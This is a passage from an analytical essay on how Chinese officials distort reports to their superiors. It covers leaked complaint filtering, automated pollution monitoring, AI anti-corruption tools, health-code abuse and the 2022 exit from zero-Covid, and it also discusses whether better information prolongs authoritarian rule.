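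Suppose the government wants to change the rules on rental deposits. The system would find the existing laws that the change affects, identify conflicts and draft new wording for officials to review. It would also simulate the economic and social effects. Once the law was in force, the system would assess the law's results against chosen measures, such as the number of disputes over deposits, and suggest amendments. Officials would make the decision at each important stage.

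Much of this is feasible with current models, especially finding conflicts between laws. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* describes the whole system as a vision not yet realised, and notes that the white paper prioritises coherent, clear legislation over "faster law". On 14 June 2026 the UAE announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which reports to the cabinet. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) explains that the authority merges three existing bodies and will manage AI, data and digital government across the federation. The government has set up offices for the plan but has not published results showing that the system correctly predicted a law's effects.

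The plan is strongest where the effects of a law show up in records, such as court cases, company registrations or rents. It is less clear how the system would detect resentment of a law. Nearly nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, who can be deported and whose right to stay often depends on a job. A tenant in that position may give up a deposit without complaining, so the number of disputes could fall even if the new law was not working.

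## Local officials who distort reports, and automated checks on them

When residents complain, higher officials hear of it only if local officials pass the complaint on, and sometimes the complaint is about those same local officials. Mayors who put extra money into a pilot at least produce real improvements, but an official who controls what superiors read can get much of the same credit by changing the report.

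The principal-agent problem is especially hard here because superiors promote officials partly on numbers that the officials help to produce. Suppose a county chief needs 8% growth to stay in the running for promotion, but the county's economy has grown by 6%. Attracting another factory would take years, but he could add some of next year's output to this year's figure in an afternoon. From the reported 8% alone, the provincial leader can't tell whether the growth was real.

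### A few numbers and their blind spots

The political scientist Jeremy Wallace, who co-wrote *Spirals of Delusion*, explains in *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts* (2022) how China came to rely on such numbers. After the disasters of Mao Zedong's rule, his successors wanted to judge local officials by results instead of ideology, but they looked at only a few measures. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, mattered most, though leaders also watched figures such as investment and government revenue. *Jeremy Wallace Lecture*, a University of Notre Dame announcement of a talk on the book, calls this "limited, quantified vision".

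Beijing had so few numbers to check that it could leave local officials to work out the rest. But problems such as pollution, debt and corruption grew in areas that nobody measured. Wallace sees Xi Jinping's tighter control as an attempt to fix these problems, and as a hedge in case he can't.

Chinese leaders knew the numbers were unreliable. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Party secretary of Liaoning province and later premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made", according to a leaked diplomatic cable. He said he looked at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead.

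Wallace used a similar check in a 2016 article. He compared provinces' reported GDP growth with growth in their electricity use, which fewer people watched, and found that the gap widened in years when provincial leaders changed. A shift from steel to services can also make GDP grow faster than electricity use, but there is no reason for such shifts to coincide with leadership changes.

Judging officials by more criteria doesn't solve the problem. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen 2018) describes internal promotion criteria that award up to 350 points, only 10 of them for GDP growth. The largest single item, at 30 points, is clean government, and failing on it can ruin an official's prospects regardless of the rest of the score. This gives officials a reason to hide corruption as well as to avoid it.

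### The complaints one prefecture left out

Researchers rarely see what officials leave out of their reports. But in December 2014, someone leaked the emails of the Party propaganda department in a prefecture in south-central China, which Pan and Chen call J Prefecture. The department tracked local complaints online and summarised them in regular reports. It sent some reports to the province and kept others inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare the two.

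Leaving aside exact duplicates, the reports from January to November 2014 contained 1,412 complaints. The department sent 590 of them (42%) to the province.

| Subject of the complaint | Found | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
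| Everything else, such as pollution and schools | About 1,010 | About 430 | 43% |

Accusations against the prefecture government made up 5.5% of the complaints the department found, but only 2.9% of those it reported to higher officials. A provincial leader who relied on the reports would have thought such accusations were about half as common as they actually were.

Accusations against the prefecture were 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up to the province, even after Pan and Chen accounted for innocent reasons the department might have had for leaving complaints out. They coded the complaints for whether they were minor or unreliable, whether the province might already have known about them, and whether the prefecture was responsible for dealing with them.

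There is weaker evidence that the department also protected counties where prefecture leaders had been born or had worked. With the same controls, the department was 11 percentage points less likely to send complaints of wrongdoing in these counties upward than complaints about other counties, but the effect was significant only at the 10% level.

The selection also made the public seem calmer than it was. The complaints with the most positive wording were 51 percentage points more likely to reach the province than those with the most negative. Complaints about problems that affected many people were 46 percentage points less likely to reach it than complaints about problems affecting one person or household, though only about 5% of complaints were of the latter kind. One complaint that never reached the province accused officers in a county of beating people for fun outside a building where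 officials were holding a conference on petitions and social stability.

The department mostly left information out rather than inventing it, which is safer. If it sends regular, accurate reports, it appears to be doing its job. Its head also has little reason to offend the prefecture's leaders, because they, not the provincial propaganda department, decide on his promotion.

The emails cover one prefecture and one channel, and provincial leaders may have learned more by telephone. But J Prefecture does not seem to have been unusual. Pan and Chen found the same career incentives in 45 of 54 randomly sampled prefectures, where prefecture leaders could still win promotion and provincial leaders had already reached a senior Party rank.

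A language model's summary of the 590 complaints would have misled the province just as the reports did. The model would help much more if the province used it to look for complaints directly instead of relying on the prefecture. About 84% of the complaints were on websites that the prefecture couldn't censor, so provincial staff could have found them, and software now makes that search easy.

The province could also compare the posts it found with the reports it received. In J Prefecture, the gap between accusations against the prefecture and all other complaints was about 3.7 times the expected random variation, so less than a year of reports would have been enough to reveal the pattern.

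Provincial leaders may not want to expose lower-level officials who hide complaints. Pan and Chen point out that if a scandal breaks, a superior who never received the complaint can plead ignorance and blame the lower level for hiding it.

### When machines took over the pollution reports

The strongest evidence that technology can stop officials from distorting data comes from research on air pollution. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examines what happened when China automated its monitoring of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across. The details below come from the pre-publication working paper.

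Under the old system, city environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. Most of the cities in the study joined the new system in 2013 or at the start of 2014. It sends readings to the central government in real time, publishes them every hour, and raises an alert when neighbouring stations report conflicting readings. The cities kept the same PM10 instruments, so the main change was that local officials could no longer easily alter the numbers before the central government received them.

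Greenstone and colleagues collected the date of the switch for 654 stations in 123 cities. They then used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at a known date. In simplified form,

reported PM10 = station's usual level + trend + season and weather + *β* × *A*

Here *A* is 0 before the switch and 1 afterwards, and the trend can differ before and after. The coefficient *β* is the jump on the day of the switch after accounting for these trends. Real pollution rises and falls over the months, but there is no reason to expect it to jump on the day a bureau loses control of the reporting.

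The jump was about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average reading after automation, so the old reports had left out roughly a third of the pollution.

Greenstone and colleagues checked whether the air had really become dirtier. Satellite measurements of haze, which city bureaus can't influence, showed no jump at the switch. Readings from American diplomatic missions in five Chinese cities showed none either. Temperature, rain, humidity and wind also did not change abruptly.

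The jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched on Beijing's deadline, which suggests that it did not arise because cities chose a convenient date. The new system also required more hours of readings for each daily average, but this rule alone could not produce the jump.

PM10 determined a city's official pollution score more than 90% of the time, so officials had much less to gain from lowering the readings for other pollutants. After automation, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide showed no statistically significant change. Officials seem to have altered mainly the readings that affected their evaluations.

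The cheating was widespread but uneven. Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities, and it was positive and statistically significant in 33. It exceeded 75 micrograms in 12 cities. The average was 29 micrograms, but giving more weight to the more precise estimates lowered it to 17, so the typical city may have cheated less than the headline figure suggests. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air underreported more.

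Reported levels were still higher up to a year after the switch, so the bureaus did not quickly find a way around the system. But in 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the sampling equipment to lower the readings, and a court later sent them to prison.

### Which reports resemble a pollution reading

Automation worked for PM10 because particle concentration is a physical quantity, instruments measured it, and Beijing received the readings directly. To lower a reading, a bureau now had to interfere with the instrument or the air around it, as the officials in Xi'an did. Much of what a government wants to know about the public does not meet all three conditions.

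| | Physical quantity? | Hard to tamper with at the source? | Do superiors get the raw record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated PM10 readings | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Hotline complaints | Sometimes | Partly | City leaders can |
| Satisfaction ratings | No | No | City leaders can |
| Opinion reports | No | No | Often not |

Sensors could confirm some complaints about physical problems. If a resident calls Beijing's hotline about a cold flat, a thermometer can show whether the heating company has fixed the radiators. No instrument can check a complaint that a clerk was rude or that a land sale was unfair.

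The value of central control also depends on which level of government has it. Calls to Beijing's 12345 hotline go to the city first, so a subdistrict can't delete them, and city leaders can watch their subdistricts quite closely. But national leaders still have to rely partly on the city's own reports to judge how well it is run.

Opinion reports are the weakest of the four because their writers can choose what to include. But the original posts often remain online, so superiors can check the official account against a source that local officials don't control, as Greenstone and colleagues did with satellites.

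### Asking callers for good ratings

Satisfaction ratings are easy to distort because officials can talk to the people who give them. Beijing's hotline figures are updated daily, weekly and monthly, according to CGTN (2026), so officials in a subdistrict near the bottom of the ranking are constantly reminded of its position.

Suppose a subdistrict handles 1,000 work orders in a month and 100 callers are unhappy with the result, so its satisfaction rate is 90%. Solving their problems might take months, but an official could instead phone all 100 before the hotline's follow-up call and ask them to say they are satisfied. If 70 agree, the rate rises to 97%. Some may agree out of sympathy, and others because they expect to need the same official's help again.

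There seems to be no reliable measure of how often this happens. Better evidence exists for a related tactic, in which officials reply on time without solving the problem. Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025), in *Mechanical Responsiveness*, studied online petitions in one district of a large Chinese city, where response rates and public satisfaction count in officials' appraisals. One of the district's services disciplines officials who fail to reply within seven days, but a reply that solves nothing can still meet the deadline.

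| What officials did | Share of 861 published cases | Average public rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem | 31% | 92 |
| Took some action, but did not necessarily solve it | 38% | 62 |
| Only replied | 31% | 31 |

When residents asked the district to remove chemical plants whose fumes were harming their health, they received a reply about a suspended rural housing project. The district's annual completion rate was 91%, but an official told Hu and colleagues that completing a case usually just means telling the petitioner the outcome. The published cases also leave out the most sensitive disputes, so the full record may be worse.

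The ratings in this district closely followed what officials had done, which suggests officials had not managed to inflate them much. Any citizen could rate a case, not only the person who had filed it, and it is harder to pressure a whole city than one caller. But only about half of the cases received a rating.

Ranking places by the number of complaints creates a worse incentive. China's national petition office used to rank provinces by "abnormal" petitioning, such as taking grievances to Beijing outside the approved channels. Local governments responded by intercepting petitioners and holding some in unofficial "black jails". The office suspended the rankings in 2013, but the city of Hefei soon started its own ranking and tied it to officials' assessments, according to a Chinese commentary translated by Dui Hua, an American human rights group.

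AI could detect some of the pressure on callers. Software that groups similar complaints could find people who said they were satisfied and then called again about the same problem. The city could also have an outside team call a random sample of callers a month later. If 97% had told the hotline they were satisfied but only 80% said so to the team, the city would know that its ratings were inflated and could rank subdistricts by the second figure. Officials could still ask callers to keep saying they were satisfied, but fewer would probably agree to do so for a month.

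### The "Zero Trust" trial

Governments can also use AI to investigate the officials themselves. The best-known Chinese trial, which its researchers called "Zero Trust", began in 2012. *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, a 2019 article by Stephen Chen in the South China Morning Post, reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the system with the Party's disciplinary bodies and that it could search more than 150 government databases.

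If a county official approved a road contract and his brother-in-law bought an expensive car the following month, the system would connect the two men through its map of family and social ties, detect the purchase and estimate the chance of corruption. It alerted the authorities if that estimate passed a set threshold. It could also check satellite images to see whether the road had been built. Investigators then had to verify the result, partly because the software gave poor explanations of how it had reached its conclusion.

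The system helped to catch 8,721 officials in 30 counties and cities, and most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Over roughly the same period, China disciplined more than 1.4 million Party members and government employees. The trial covered about 1% of the country's administrative area, so a proportional share would be about 14,000. The comparison is crude, since many of the trial areas were remote, but it means the total doesn't show whether the software caught people whom ordinary investigators would have missed. The article also gives no figure for false alarms.

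The researchers had chosen poor, isolated places to avoid provoking powerful officials. Even so, several local governments in Hunan province, including Mayang county and the city of Huaihua, switched the system off. One researcher said they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology", and the team saw little or no hope of a national rollout.

Corrupt officials have reasons to resist such a system, but honest ones may too. A false alarm could damage a career, and an official can't easily answer a software-generated accusation that comes without an explanation. Some officials questioned whether any law allowed the system to search sensitive databases. A disciplinary official in Jiangxi province said that nobody had been willing to hand over the data, though they usually did so under "a bit of pressure". The local governments did not comment, so it is also possible that some found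 the system unhelpful.

### What inspectors use in 2026

Official support for such tools is now much stronger. *AI big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang Zekun, 2026) reports that the Party's top anti-corruption body called in January 2026 for more use of technology in its investigations. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes new guidelines on using AI to supervise public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts. In Zhejiang province, investigators detained an administrator of state assets after software flagged several tenders. They found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of the committees that judged the bids.

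An October 2026 article by Lü Jingsheng, translated by Cowhig (2026), gives more examples. In Xuyong county, Sichuan, software compared nearly ten years of rural project records. Investigators then identified 35 suspicious winning bids and opened cases against seven people. In another Sichuan county, software flagged a nursing home for spending 20% more per resident than the county average, and investigators found that its deputy director had invented care subsidies. The city of Jingmen, in Hubei, built 43 models that flagged more than 3,900 suspicious records and produced 85 leads. One lead for about every 46 flags is manageable if checking a record takes a few minutes.

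Lü advocates these systems and chose successful cases, so readers can learn little from the examples about how often the software fails. But they show why the software is better at detecting financial corruption than at measuring public opinion. A bribe or a false subsidy often leaves records with a bank, a contractor or another office, and an official who wanted to hide it would have to change all of them consistently. Someone who hides a dislike of the government may leave no record of it.

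Most of Lü's examples concern fairly junior people, such as a village financial administrator and a former deputy bureau director. This may be because of who controls the software. Jingmen's models belong to the inspection office of the city's Party committee, which has good reason to investigate the city's lower officials but much less reason to send the province evidence against the city's leaders. The propaganda department in J Prefecture was in the same position. AI may therefore help each level of government watch the level below without making its reports to the level above more honest.

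### Automated systems that officials can still change

A local government can also misuse an automated system if it controls the settings. During the pandemic, China's health code app gave people a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could stop them from travelling. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings and planned to protest. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' codes red to keep them away, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. A national leader who looked only at the health data would have mistaken a banking scandal for a cluster of infection risks.

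Companies that sell auditing software can also distort the results, because they want their customers to renew their contracts. If a county chief finds the alerts embarrassing, the company can raise the threshold until the alerts stop, then advertise the drop in alerts as a drop in corruption. If the customer is an inspection office that needs to look busy, the company can lower the threshold to produce more alerts. In both cases, the superiors who read the results would learn very little about corruption.

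Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that automation can make bad data look authoritative. A provincial leader may doubt a county chief who says his officials are honest, but may be less likely to question a dashboard that gives the county an integrity score of 96.4. To check the score, the province would need to know who set the threshold and which records the county had supplied, and to test the software on cases the county had not chosen.

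Language models also make it easy to fake paperwork. In a few minutes, an official could generate inspection reports for 50 building sites without visiting any of them, and each report could have different details. Software that looks for copied text would find nothing. The province would do better to compare the reports with location records from the official's phone, or to send someone to a few of the sites.

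## When leaders know and do not act: the end of zero-Covid

Even if every county reported honestly, national leaders would still have to decide how to respond. China's exit from zero-Covid in 2022 is a useful case for studying that decision because journalists and scholars have pieced together much of what the leaders heard and when. Zero-Covid was the policy of stopping every outbreak through mass testing, contact tracing, quarantine and lockdowns. It kept infections in China very low for two years. Many medical experts began to doubt that the policy could last after the arrival of Omicron, a variant that was less deadly but spread much faster.

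Much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials and advisers who spoke after the exit from zero-Covid had gone badly, when they had reason to remember their advice as better than it was.

### Shanghai, March to May

In March 2022, a committee of public health experts sent the State Council, China's cabinet, a report of more than 100 pages on preparing to reopen. The report proposed more vaccination, stocks of antiviral drugs, extra intensive care beds and home isolation for mild cases, according to the Associated Press' *Ignoring experts, China's sudden zero-COVID exit cost lives* (2023). It also proposed relaxing controls first on the island of Hainan, as a pilot. No account shows whether Xi Jinping read the report.

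Shanghai was already trying a lighter approach, sealing individual buildings instead of the whole city. The political scientist Dali Yang describes what happened next in a chapter of Henry's *Party Watch Annual Report 2022* (2023). On 23 March, police announced that they were investigating two people for posting that Shanghai would lock down. On 26 March, Wu Fan, a leading health adviser to the city, told reporters that Shanghai was too important to the country to lock down. The city announced a lockdown the next evening.

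Most of the information reaching Beijing that month supported a lockdown. Neighbouring provinces complained that Shanghai's cases were spreading to them. Hong Kong, where many elderly people were unvaccinated, had the highest Covid death rate in the world. Dali Yang concludes that Xi himself intervened, a reasonable inference from the timing and from phrases in the city's announcement that resembled Xi's way of speaking.

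Shanghai's lockdown was supposed to last four days in each half of the city, but it went on for two months. Families ran short of food, and volunteers later listed more than 200 people who had died at least partly because they could not get medical care. Residents complained furiously online. Vice Premier Sun Chunlan, who ran the national Covid response, had been in the city since 2 April, so the leadership almost certainly knew about the shortages. On 5 May, Xi told the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's seven most senior leaders, to fight all speech that distorted, questioned or negated the policy, so he evidently knew that people were questioning it.

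Opinion polls could also have warned the leaders. *The Rally Effect of the COVID-19 Pandemic and the White Paper Movement* (Guan, Guang and colleagues, 2024) uses a national survey repeated eight times to track trust in the central government. Trust rose after the Wuhan lockdown of 2020, stayed high for over two years, and fell back to its pre-pandemic level after the Shanghai lockdown. It is unclear whether the leaders saw this survey or a similar one of their own.

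Even with a poll, however, leaders would not have had a clear course of action. China Data Lab's *How (Un)popular is COVID-Zero?* found that Shanghai residents were more likely than other people to want tremendous change, but also more likely to want the policy resolutely upheld.

### The Health Code and the Henan depositors

The Health Code app set each person's colour from their travel and health information, and a red code meant 14 days of quarantine, according to Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*. The app therefore both measured infection risk and confined people based on it.

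Quarantine rules gave people a reason to hide infections even when officials used the testing system honestly. In Shanghai in May 2022, a single positive test could send everyone in a building to a quarantine centre. Dali Yang reports that neighbours plotted to stop people who had tested positive on home tests from taking the official test. Harsher penalties for a positive result therefore made the official results less informative about where the virus was.

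In the Henan banking case, the red codes had nothing to do with the virus. Depositors had begun travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, after the banks stopped cash withdrawals in April. Some of them told Luo (2022) that their codes had been green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at the city's main station.

The city's disciplinary body later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou, Sixth Tone reports. According to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*, two officials responsible for "social control" in the city's epidemic headquarters made the decision without authorisation. Those who carried it out included a social-stability official and a manager at a data company. The authorities punished five officials in June, but depositors' codes were turning red again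 in July.

The scandal became public within days, and the punishments show that officials with power over those responsible knew about it. No public evidence shows what Xi or the Standing Committee heard about it.

False codes make the app's data less useful to health officials. Suppose 300 people in a city have red codes because they may be infected. If officials add 1,317 false ones, 81% of the city's 1,617 red codes have nothing to do with the virus. An analyst could remove the false codes only if the officials who issued them confessed and identified them.

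The effect on people's behaviour may last longer. People who fear that scanning a code will keep them from their savings have a reason to stop scanning, and if they stop, contact tracers lose track of where they have been. Nobody seems to have measured how many people reacted this way.

### Waiting for the congress

On 28 July, the Politburo declared that officials should judge the costs of zero-Covid in political terms. Scientists in Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan wrote internal petitions urging the government to prepare for reopening. Officials told them to keep quiet until after the Party congress in October, which was expected to give Xi a third term. It is not known how far up the petitions went.

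On 13 October, three days before the congress opened, a man named Peng Lifa hung banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing. They called for food instead of tests and freedom instead of lockdowns, and urged people to strike until Xi was gone. Police quickly removed the banners, but pictures spread online, and people copied the slogans onto the walls of public toilets.

The authorities noticed Peng's protest, and Beijing's police then told photocopy shops to register their customers' real names (Thornton 2023, *The A4 Movement*). But Peng, like A in the example of the ten citizens, acted alone, and nobody could tell from this how many others were close to protesting. Xi told the congress that the fight against the virus had achieved "significant positive results".

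### From partial easing to the White Paper protests

After the congress, the advice became blunter and reached more senior leaders. In late October, Wang Huning, a member of the Standing Committee, held a closed meeting with medical experts and senior officials. He repeatedly asked how many people would die in the worst case if controls ended, according to the Reuters report *How China's new No.2 hastened the end of Xi's zero-COVID policy* (Zhu, Tian and Tham, 2023). An acquaintance of Zhong Nanshan, one of China's best-known doctors, told the Associated Press that Zhong wrote to Xi twice to say that zero-Covid was unsustainable. In early November, Zhong showed Sun figures from Hong Kong on Omicron's low fatality rate.

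Business leaders were also complaining. After workers climbed the fences of Foxconn's huge iPhone factory in Zhengzhou to escape confinement, the company's founder warned China's leaders in a letter that the country could lose its place in global manufacturing.

On 10 November, Xi said that zero-Covid would continue. The next day, the government issued twenty measures that shortened quarantine and narrowed lockdowns. Local officials did not know which message to follow, and they had good reason to be cautious because, as Thornton notes, the authorities had already disciplined more than 4,000 officials over outbreaks by May.

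Some of the public was frightened too. When a rumour spread that the city of Shijiazhuang would be a pilot site for reopening, parents kept their children home from school and residents stockpiled medicine. Three people told Zhu and colleagues that Xi wavered as cases rose and wanted to return to strict controls. On 22 November, someone asked the health authorities in a widely shared post whether anyone had ever wiped out an influenza virus. Censors soon deleted the post.

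Two days later, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Parts of the city had been under lockdown for more than 100 days, and many people believed that sealed doors had trapped the victims. Officials denied this and blamed the residents' poor "self-rescue skills". Protests began in Urumqi and spread over the weekend to at least 39 cities. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the White Paper movement its name, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down.

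The leaders did not need software to notice this. On 1 December, Xi told the visiting president of the European Council, Charles Michel, that people, mainly students, were frustrated after three years of Covid. So he had heard about the protests, though he may not have realized how widespread the anger was, as factory workers and middle-class city residents had also been protesting.

Nobody outside the leadership knows exactly when Xi decided to end zero-Covid. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, infers that the Standing Committee held an emergency meeting on Sunday 27 November. That morning, a *People's Daily* column used to state the leadership's position promised to maintain the policy, but the next day's column did not mention it. A few days later, a district in Hangzhou announced that its officials had studied the "spirit" of an undated Standing Committee meeting. These are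 good clues, but there is no official record of the meeting.

On 7 December, the government abandoned most testing, quarantine and Health Code requirements. Hospitals were soon overwhelmed. Stanford SCCEI's *Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China’s Zero-COVID Exit* describes a study that used deaths among more than 10,000 prominent Chinese people to estimate that the wave of infections that followed the policy's end caused 1.44 million to 2.56 million excess deaths nationwide.

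### Ignorance, commitment or a change already under way

One explanation for the delay is that the leaders lacked information, and some officials did falsify case numbers. An official at a disease control centre in a large city told Zhu and colleagues that he had cut reported infections by up to 50%, and some village officials also reported too few cases.

Underreporting can't explain months of inaction, because infections were growing so quickly. *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit from ‘zero-COVID’* (Goldberg, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that infections doubled every 4.7 days in the two weeks before the November easing. If officials consistently reported half the true number, the figure leaders saw would have matched the true number less than five days earlier.

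The argument that the leaders were uninformed would be much stronger if leaked briefings from the summer left out the food shortages and the experts' doubts. They may not have known, however, how many people were ready to protest, and the protesters probably didn't know either.

A second explanation is that the leaders had the information but were committed to the policy. Xi's speech in May and the instruction to wait for the congress support this. So does the timing, since serious discussion of an exit began within days of the congress.

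After the deaths in Hong Kong, a leader might reasonably have kept zero-Covid in place until more elderly people had been vaccinated. But a government that was waiting for this reason should have spent the summer vaccinating them and buying drugs, and Pei finds little evidence of even basic preparation. Modelling cited by the Associated Press suggests that better vaccination and supplies of antivirals could have prevented 200,000 to 300,000 deaths. A record of Xi reading the March report and rejecting it would come close to settling whether he knew and chose not to act.

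The third explanation is that the leaders were already changing course because of the policy's cost and the spread of the virus. Cases were rising rapidly while the old controls were still in force. Pei estimates that zero-Covid added about 229 billion yuan to public health spending in 2022, mostly for local governments. One subdistrict leader in Beijing said his office had run out of money to pay testing companies and could no longer enforce the policy.

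Four people told Zhu and colleagues that officials had been planning to reopen gradually and return to normal in March 2023. A written plan from before the Urumqi fire, with a timetable and orders for medicine, would be much stronger evidence than officials' memories. If the plan was real, it was not firm, because Xi reportedly tried to slow the reopening in mid-November.

Commitment seems to best explain the period from April to October, while cost and contagion explain why the policy began to loosen in November. Pei thinks the protests then determined when and how suddenly the policy ended, and several state employees told the Associated Press much the same. Before the protests, the leaders had already heard from doctors and businesspeople that the policy was failing. The protests added some information about how angry people were, but also made that anger more dangerous to ignore. According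 to two of the Reuters sources, top leaders decided that the protesters posed a greater political risk than the virus.

### Advice under personal rule

Xi's power made it risky to tell him that zero-Covid was failing. Lai's *Zero-COVID Policy in China* attributes the harshness of the 2022 controls to a move away from pragmatic authoritarianism since 2013. Wu Fan reportedly had to make an internal self-criticism for saying that Shanghai should not lock down. Liang Wannian, who headed the government's expert group on Covid, kept defending the policy and rejected suggestions for reopening. "He knows what Xi wants to hear", said Ray Yip, who founded the China office of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

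Critics also worded their advice to protect themselves. Wu Zunyou, the chief epidemiologist at China's disease control centre, wrote in an internal document dated 28 October that Beijing city's excessive controls had "no scientific basis", but he called the central government's policy "absolutely correct". A leader who took the document literally would conclude that local officials were the problem.

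The mathematician Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma: The Distortion of Information Flow in Autocratic Regimes*, modelled how such distortions build up. A ruler sets a target and responds when the country falls short of it. In simplified form,

response = *α* × (true shortfall − hidden shortfall)

Here *α* is how strongly the ruler reacts to bad news. If the country is 10 points short and advisers hide 8 of them, the ruler responds as though the gap were 2. An adviser who then tells the truth looks incompetent, because the gap seems to jump from 2 to 10, so it is safer to keep hiding it. In the model, the ruler governs effectively for a few months to a year. Performance then declines over many years, while the ruler believes things are going reasonably well.

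The result depends heavily on Putkaradze's assumption that advisers almost never become more honest. But several did in 2022, as soon as the congress was over, so the model fits the advisers' silence that summer better than their arguments in November.

Putkaradze also draws on research suggesting that autocrats accept less competent advisers in exchange for loyalty, as in the model of Putin's decision to invade Ukraine. At the October congress, Xi filled the new Standing Committee with loyalists. Yet one of them, Li Qiang, a long-time ally who had run Shanghai during its lockdown, reportedly resisted Xi's wish to slow the reopening. In May, the outgoing premier, Li Keqiang, had seemed to sympathise with complaints about the policy but had little power to change it. A ruler may tolerate disagreement from a trusted ally that he would punish in a rival, though this is one case and it rests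 on anonymous sources.

### What faster information could have changed

Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the abrupt end of zero-Covid as an example of "threshold whiplash", in which automated control tightens until it causes a backlash and the government suddenly loosens it. The Health Code made the controls more rigid, but officials could have changed its rules at any time. The events of 2022 suggest that the political calendar and fear of punishment mattered more than this rigidity.

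AI can shorten the time it takes leaders to learn of a problem. If software had cut the time it took for complaints about food in Shanghai to reach Beijing from, say, a week to an hour, leaders would have learned of the shortages almost a week earlier. But they kept the city locked down for weeks after they almost certainly knew. More than seven months passed between the experts' report in March and the first easing in November, and very little of that delay was due to the time it took leaders to learn of the problem.

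Better analysis could have helped more once the leaders were willing to consider an exit. Wang Huning wanted to know how many people might die, and good models could have compared reopening at different speeds and shown which districts had the most unvaccinated elderly people. Software could also have helped track the epidemic after mass testing ended. Goldberg and colleagues found that official case counts began to fall after 27 November while infections were still rising. They had to reconstruct the December wave partly from an online survey.

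A leader could also put the question to a language model in private. The model might answer more bluntly than Liang did, since it would have no career to lose. But officials with careers to protect would still set it up and choose its data, and they could give it the halved case counts.

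## Whether better information prolongs authoritarian rule

Good information appears to be neither necessary nor sufficient for an authoritarian government to survive. China's leaders ended zero-Covid late and with little preparation, which led to more than a million deaths by one estimate, yet they stayed in power. East Germany's leaders knew a great deal through one of the most pervasive secret police forces in history, but lost power within a few months in 1989. Better information might still help governments survive on average, but most of the relevant research measures AI and other digital tools as instruments of repression.

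### How researchers measure durability

A regime is the group in power and its rules for choosing leaders, so a regime can survive a leader's death or retirement. In the data used in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2020), Egypt had a single regime from 1952 to 2011, although Nasser, Sadat and Mubarak ruled in turn. Another regime began in 2013.

The researchers record whether each regime collapsed in a given year. They leave out regimes that a foreign army overthrew, such as Saddam Hussein's in 2003. From 2001 to 2017 they count 41 collapses, a yearly risk of 3.8%.

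If the risk stays the same every year, a regime's expected survival is

years = 1 / yearly risk

A regime with a constant 4% risk of falling each year would last 25 years on average. If better information cut the risk to 3%, the average would rise by about eight years, to 33. A few very long-lived regimes pull these averages up. Half of the regimes with a 4% risk would fall within 17 years, and half of those with a 3% risk within 23.

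A difference of this size matters a great deal to the people living under the regime, but it would be hard to detect. Suppose 50 dictatorships adopt AI and 50 do not, and AI cuts the yearly risk of collapse from 4% to 3%. Over ten years, one would expect 15 collapses among the adopters and 20 among the others. But even if AI did nothing, the adopters would have at least five fewer collapses nearly a quarter of the time by luck. To have a good chance of telling the effect from luck, a researcher would need about 5,300 years of regime history in each group, which 50 regimes would take more than a century to produce. The 2001–2017 data cover only about 1,100 years of regime history across all dictatorships.

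Governments also choose whether to buy AI, and their reasons can distort the comparison in either direction. If rich monarchies with a 1% risk buy it and poor military governments with a 7% risk don't, AI will appear to prolong rule even if it has no effect. If the buyers are mostly governments that expect an uprising, it will look useless or harmful even if it helps them stay in power.

### Digital repression across dictatorships and within them

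*How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, a February 2020 article for general readers by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, argued that digital tools have made dictatorships far more durable. Between 1946 and 2000, the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years, and since then it has ruled for nearly 25. Of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had used considerably more digital repression than those that fell.

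The first comparison is weak evidence about technology. The regimes in China and North Korea were already about fifty years old in 2000, so digital tools can't explain how they had lasted that long. Coups also fell from about a third of dictatorships' collapses before 2001 to about 9% afterwards, and software may have had little to do with that decline.

The same three researchers tested the second comparison more carefully in their technical paper, published a month later. They built an index from experts' ratings of six practices, including how much each government filtered the internet, monitored social media and shut either of them down. Shutting down the internet requires no AI, so the index measures digital repression in general.

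Regimes that scored one unit higher on the digital repression index (slightly more than a standard deviation) had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against a baseline of 3.7%. If digital repression caused the whole difference, expected survival would rise from 27 years to about 42. But the result was not statistically significant with two more common methods.

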